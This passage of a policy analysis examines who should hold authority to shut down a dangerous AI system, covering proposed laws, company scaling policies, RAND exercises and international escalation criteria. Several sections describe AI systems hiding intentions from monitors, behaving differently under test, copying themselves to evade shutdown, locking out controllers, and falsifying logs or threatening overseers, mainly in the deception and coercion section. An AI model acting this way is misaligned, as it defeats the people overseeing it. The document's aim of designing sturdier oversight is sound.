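| California's recommendations | "The state" | An emergency | — | — |
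| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | No expiry date | Hearing, sometimes after the measure; EU courts |
| China's emergency and internet laws (in force) | Regulators; State Council for network limits | A serious violation, or a major security emergency | Until the government judges the danger controlled | Administrative appeal or lawsuit |

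### Unclear triggers and routine emergencies

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Lieu's bill does fairly well at specifying who decides, but it is much weaker on when a shutdown is justified.

One trigger is a model concealing an "intention" from a monitoring mechanism. Officials would have to decide whether the model had an intention, which specialists dispute, and then whether it had hidden it. A model that behaves better when it appears to detect a test might already qualify. If ordinary models meet the trigger every week, it no longer limits the secretary, and the only protection left is the requirement that the action be proportionate. California's plan is even vaguer. State officials could shut down systems "they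 deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

Frazier also wrote the Cato Institute article warning that fear of AI could make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs, so the two pieces are not independent. But the warning looks more pressing now than when he published it in October. If the pending proposals all became law, Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and California could each stop the same model on their own judgement. That would recreate the any-one rule, which produces many false stops. An official who did nothing after an alarming headline would also risk looking negligent if another official acted.

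Supporters can reply that the government already uses emergency power over AI, as it did against Anthropic, with worse limits than the bill would set. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" instead, and a company would be better off with a right to reconsideration. This argument would be much stronger if the bill made its own procedure the only way to order a shutdown, but as written, the bill adds a new power and leaves the old one in place.

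Lieu's office also points to a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. Many of those voters may not want a cabinet secretary to control it, though.

### Whether the switch would become a target

CyberScoop's article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year. The article argues that a mandatory kill switch would likewise build a weakness into systems that banks, power grids and water companies depend on. Foreign governments might refuse to buy American AI that Washington could turn off.

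The analogy between the Clipper Chip and Lieu's bill is weaker than it looks. The chip's flaw let users evade government access but did not let strangers listen to their calls. The government would also have held the chip's keys, whereas Lieu's bill leaves the controls with the developer. DW explains that the company would disable or throttle technical processes rather than use a physical switch. Developers can already do this, as Anthropic showed in June.

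A fast, well-rehearsed way to turn off a model everywhere would be an attractive target, especially if hospitals come to rely on the model. Someone could steal the credentials of the employee who operates it, or forge an order from the secretary. The bill has no procedure for authenticating an order. A company could reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve a complete shutdown and by calling Homeland Security on a known number to confirm the order. The bill requires the department to consider, when writing its rules, whether shutdown measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it does not repeat this requirement for the secretary's orders.

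The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A sufficiently capable system might disable a kill switch before anyone used it, which is an objection to relying on the switch but a poor reason to go without one for less capable systems that could not disable it.

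Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust agents with more important work if the developer can stop them. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank, but if so, companies already have a reason to build a way to stop them. The case for a legal requirement is stronger where the harm falls on those who never chose the product, as it did on Hugging Face.

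CyberScoop's article instead proposes mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability. These would make incidents rarer, but officials would still need a way to respond to one. The article's objection that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger is harder to answer, because a small company with revenue well below $500 million could run a dangerous agent on someone else's model. Lieu acknowledges that the bill does not cover open-weight models either.

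### Legal obstacles to cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues argue that policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. They find that if the developer could not stop a rogue system, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly.

American electricity law is mostly about keeping the power on. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency, but does not mention disconnecting a customer. The 15-day orders under section 215A are meant to protect the grid, so they might help if an AI agent attacked power stations, but probably not if it attacked hospitals from a data centre whose electrical equipment was working normally. Utilities can generally disconnect a customer whose wiring is dangerous, but that authority does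 not clearly extend to what the customer's computers are doing.

The rules also don't anticipate a facility that could harm people thousands of miles away and need an immediate response, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then. The equipment is less of a problem than the law, as Texas shows. A 2025 law there lets the grid operator cut off large new users, including data centres, during a severe power shortage, but nothing similar covers an AI emergency.

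Colgan and colleagues base their case on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware, where a utility's lawyers would still want to see a valid order. They do not base it on a threat to civilisation, because officials would then probably disregard the legal obstacles. They concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Axios also points out that there is "no single plug to pull", because powerful systems run across many computers.

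The paper's criticism is partly unfair to the newest proposals. Lieu's bill requires shutdown capabilities and compliance checks, and California published its plan for verified containment protocols three weeks after the paper appeared. But both proposals rely on the developer still being able to act.

In their hypothetical case of an adapted model on leased servers, the mid-sized firm running the model would probably earn too little for Lieu's bill to cover it. The original developer would be covered but would have no control over the altered model, and the owner of the building would be covered only if it also sold frontier AI on a large scale. The secretary could therefore issue a valid order that nobody covered by the bill was able to carry out. To fix this, Congress would have to let the order also bind data centres, network operators and utilities, and compensate them for their losses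 if the order was a mistake.

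## Who could hold the authority over AI, and how that person could fail

Each possible holder of the authority lacks something that another has. Representative Lieu's bill would let the homeland security secretary order an AI system shut down, but the secretary might not hear of an incident until two weeks after the company did. The company's on-call engineer might see the first alarm within minutes but would have no authority over anyone else's data centre.

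### Six possible holders

The entries in this table are estimates based on how similar posts have worked, because nobody has measured them for AI incidents.

| Holder | Speed | Access to facts | Legal power | Conflict of interest | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Minutes | Sees alarms and logs directly, but perhaps for only one team | Company systems, within a stated permission | Works for the company that would lose money | A manager |
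| Chief executive or safety officer | Minutes to hours, if reachable | Relies on staff, but can demand more | All the company's systems | Revenue, rivals and reputation | The board and the courts |
| Minister | Hours to days once informed | Relies on the company | Broad, if a law provides it | Political friends and enemies; fear of blame | Legislature, courts and voters |
| AI security institute | Days; hours if it had staff on duty | Has tested some models, but may lack live data | Mostly advisory | Needs companies' cooperation and ministers' money | Ministers and the legislature |
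| Joint command of company and government | Minutes to days, depending on what they agreed beforehand | The best, if members share what they know | Whatever each member already has | Members want different things | Several bodies, so responsibility may be unclear |
| International body | Days to weeks | Whatever governments and companies report | Little or none over companies | National rivalries | Member governments |

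An engineer is the natural choice to order a short pause, which requires little besides speed. Longer stops are harder for an engineer to judge, because someone watching one group of agents may not know that a hospital uses the same model or that another team saw a related alarm last month.

A chief executive can find out both, and can phone the head of a cloud provider and expect an answer, but also has a lot to lose from a long shutdown. A safety officer has a narrower job, which helps only if the chief executive can't end the officer's career for doing it.

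Ministers can be quick too, as the Commerce Department was in June. Their main weakness is a lack of their own evidence. An AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could supply some. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes giving these institutes formal roles in a crisis. Their agreements with frontier developers already give them access that other public bodies lack.

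Under the Chatham House proposal, events defined in advance would activate a government's emergency powers. Officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict a system, within limits set by judges and strict transparency rules. Someone would still have to decide whether such an event had happened. If the institute made that finding and a minister gave the order, neither could easily declare an emergency for self-serving reasons.

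But an institute also has conflicts of interest. If it depends on a company's goodwill for access, it may hesitate to call the company's product dangerous. It may also have tested the model before release, so raising the alarm would mean admitting that its tests had missed something.

A joint command could combine the engineer's knowledge of the system with the minister's power over other companies. But like unified command, it would have no one to break a tie. The members could agree in advance on who makes which decisions, for example by letting the company pause a model at once and letting the government extend the pause.

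An international body is the least plausible commander. Wilkinson and colleagues find that most such bodies can't enforce anything against powerful states or companies. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees little reason to bind them by treaty, while China won't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. The World Health Organization had no way to make governments cooperate during the Covid-19 pandemic.

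### Who decides under the companies' own rules

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the company's main safety decisions to two people. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

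The board and the trust must approve the assessment if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe the argument that "our rivals are doing it anyway."

These rules are for planned decisions. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. The procedures for the reports and the policy's governance rules do not specify who may halt a running model at night, or what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

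OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work differently. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes an incident response plan and teams that can contain an incident, but it names no single person who may halt a model. The 30-minute rule of August went further by giving that decision to the safety, security and research teams, though still not to one person.

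OpenAI has meanwhile made stopping a model much faster. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards. In research work, it can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The slowest step in stopping research work is now likely to be a person's decision to do so.

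Google DeepMind's framework also has internal alerts, tied to "critical capability levels." *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits all three companies with clear triggers and named decision-making bodies. But the triggers mostly concern one type of danger inside one company. They give little guidance on, for example, a model that copies itself to outside servers and then does nothing obviously harmful. The cloud provider running those servers would need to know what the developer planned to do, and might never have asked before.

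### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

Smith and colleagues at RAND held their four sessions over two months in 2025. Each lasted two hours, with a different group playing the president's security officials. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group had eleven analysts and a single official.

The fictional cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and hit vehicles, robots, water systems and power systems. By the second half of the session, the AI agents behind it were taking over factories.

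The players' view of who was behind the attack mattered most for how they would treat China. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible.

Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. An emergency plan could let the holder of the authority take such steps immediately, but require better evidence before any action against a particular culprit.

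Every group wanted to shut down selected machines, but players doubted that the government could do it. The government had more legal power than anyone else in the scenario but almost no information of its own. Players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. They also lacked a quick way to examine an AI model, since most people with the skills to do so work for AI companies.

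RAND chose a scenario in which AI agents had gone rogue, so the results can't show how likely that is.

### Commercial pressure and political favour

Someone who holds this authority and works for an AI company may know that a model is dangerous and still find reasons to keep it running. Anthropic's first scaling policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the policy that replaced it in February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety case, but only while the company believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

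Mengesha explains that companies drift this way because the company that slows down bears most of the burden of caution, while the benefits spread across society. Managers also tend to resist precise triggers because they take away room to bargain with regulators and respond to rivals.

OpenAI's pause in August is some evidence on the other side. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "is a good time to slow down", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But the breach was already public by then, and a warning that only the company had seen would be a harder test.

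A company can reduce the pressure on whoever holds the authority by making that person difficult to fire. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why outsiders can't take independence on trust. The Associated Press reported that the company said it fired them for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, not over safety concerns or for speaking out.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

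Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can enforce a genuine rule and still frighten the people it relies on to raise concerns. The dispute is about how information was handled, not about a decision to halt a model.

Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and lets them report to someone outside the safety officer's control. Somani and colleagues want governments to provide whistleblower safeguards as well. These protections for people who report problems may not cover people who stop a profitable model. Anthropic's governance rules also do not specify who may dismiss the safety officer.

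One remedy is to let only the board remove the holder, with written reasons that an outside reviewer can read. Because that could leave an incompetent person in charge during an emergency, the chief executive could be allowed to suspend the holder at once, with a deputy stepping in until the board decides. The board would have to choose the deputy too, or the chief executive could replace a stubborn holder with an obedient one.

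A minister could similarly be swayed by political favour, shutting down a critic's model or sparing a friend's. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly told Anthropic at a meeting to loosen its safeguards for military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. The meeting coincided with the company's policy change in February, which does not prove that one caused the other. An official who could also take the company's models offline could make a much bigger threat.

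Applying the same written trigger to every company would help, and so would requiring a finding of danger from a separate agency. The agency would be a weak check if the minister set its budget and could replace its head.

### Overload and absence

The RAND players had to work out who had attacked, what would come next, which systems to disconnect, what to tell the public and whether to call Beijing. A single holder doing all of this would soon be overloaded, as the police duty officer in Manchester was. Giving the holder only the decision to stop the system would prevent that, but the holder would then depend on other people to pass on what they learn.

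The holder may also be asleep, on a flight, or present but unaware of being in charge, as the police chief at Uvalde was. Deputies who take over after a fixed number of minutes solve much of this problem, unless they depend on the same telephone network as the holder or are at the same company retreat.

Reorganisations can remove a post. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times later reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. Whichever is true, a plan that gives emergency authority to a team should specify who inherits it if the team disappears.

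A default rule covers the case where nobody answers, but it also lets anyone trigger the default by keeping the authority holder from answering the phone. An attacker who did this would cause some lost work if the default were a short pause, but could get a system restarted or kept running if that were the default.

### Deception and coercion by the AI system

An AI system working against its overseers could cause some of these failures deliberately. It could falsify logs, block calls, impersonate staff or flood an engineer with false alarms. It could also threaten the person holding the authority, perhaps by saying it will release private information or damage something the public depends on.

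Somani and colleagues list deception and self-preservation among the warning signs that researchers have identified in advanced models. They add that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that developers do most of the checking, with limited validation by outsiders. A person who holds the authority and has read a reassuring test report may therefore be too slow to suspect the system.

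Keeping a single holder's name secret would make it harder for strangers to coerce that person, but the company's staff need to know whom to call, and an agent that reads their messages could learn the name.

The main defence against deception is information that the system can't alter, such as records kept on separate machines and read by someone outside the incident. This is getting harder to arrange. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The holder's supposedly independent evidence may then come from a model that is closely related to the suspect system and shares many of its blind spots.

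Communications need similar protection. In one of the RAND sessions, players pointed out that a rogue agent might have compromised most ordinary telecommunications, so they would need a separate, trusted channel. A company could require the holder to confirm, in person or with a second employee, any instruction to cancel a pause.

The company could require a holder who receives a threat to report it and hand over authority to the deputy, and could treat any threat from the system as grounds for a pause. A frightened holder might hide the threat, so someone else should be able to see the system's messages. An outsider could also fake a threat to get a competitor's model switched off. That risk is tolerable for an hour-long pause but not for a month-long shutdown, which should require evidence from more than one person.

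### Crossing borders

An agent can copy itself to another country before a minister can telephone that country's government. In every RAND session, players wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, adds that officials should use such a channel before they publicly blame anyone abroad. An accusation could end the cooperation needed to contain the agent.

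Governments also need to know when to call. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. In plain terms, they ask:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as with some military uses?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, model weights leaving the developer's hands, or the developer losing control?
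4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, at a severe or catastrophic level?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Any event on the third list triggers immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed harm. The idea comes from international health rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Other incidents can lead to full escalation, an alert to other governments, or no international action.

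Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. A state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude met an immediate trigger. Sexualised fake images, produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, qualified only when the assessors counted them together. Even then, they did not reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm, so the result depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

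The third criterion would probably have required escalation of the Hugging Face breach as soon as OpenAI knew its agents had attacked another company, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. Gomez and colleagues note that developers see most hazards first and have the least reason to report them, which they regard as an argument for mandatory reporting. The OECD framework's 29 criteria for describing incidents would make the reports easier to compare, but neither scheme gives anyone authority to act on them.

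Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the international network of AI security institutes host rapid-response teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. The teams could help diagnose a threat and coordinate the response. A team of allies would be quicker to set up than a global one, but it would leave out China, which the RAND players considered vital if AI agents were spreading worldwide.

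Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments file plans for set scenarios, stating what would trigger them to act and what they would do. They could post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. That would make empty promises expensive, but it could encourage companies to choose triggers that almost never occur.

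Capability-based planning is a broader method, in which a government works out what it must be able to do across many possible crises instead of predicting the most likely one. Planning around a prediction can leave a government unprepared for a different crisis. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms.

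In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried the method on four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, they varied three features of the scenario, giving eight combinations. They then rated whether a government could use each capability in time, how much it would help and whether anything could replace it.

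Only 13 of the 65 listed capabilities were rated, none more than twice, so the numbers are illustrative. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological and cyber crises than for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government could name an excellent decision-maker and still fail because nobody could find the rented servers running the model.
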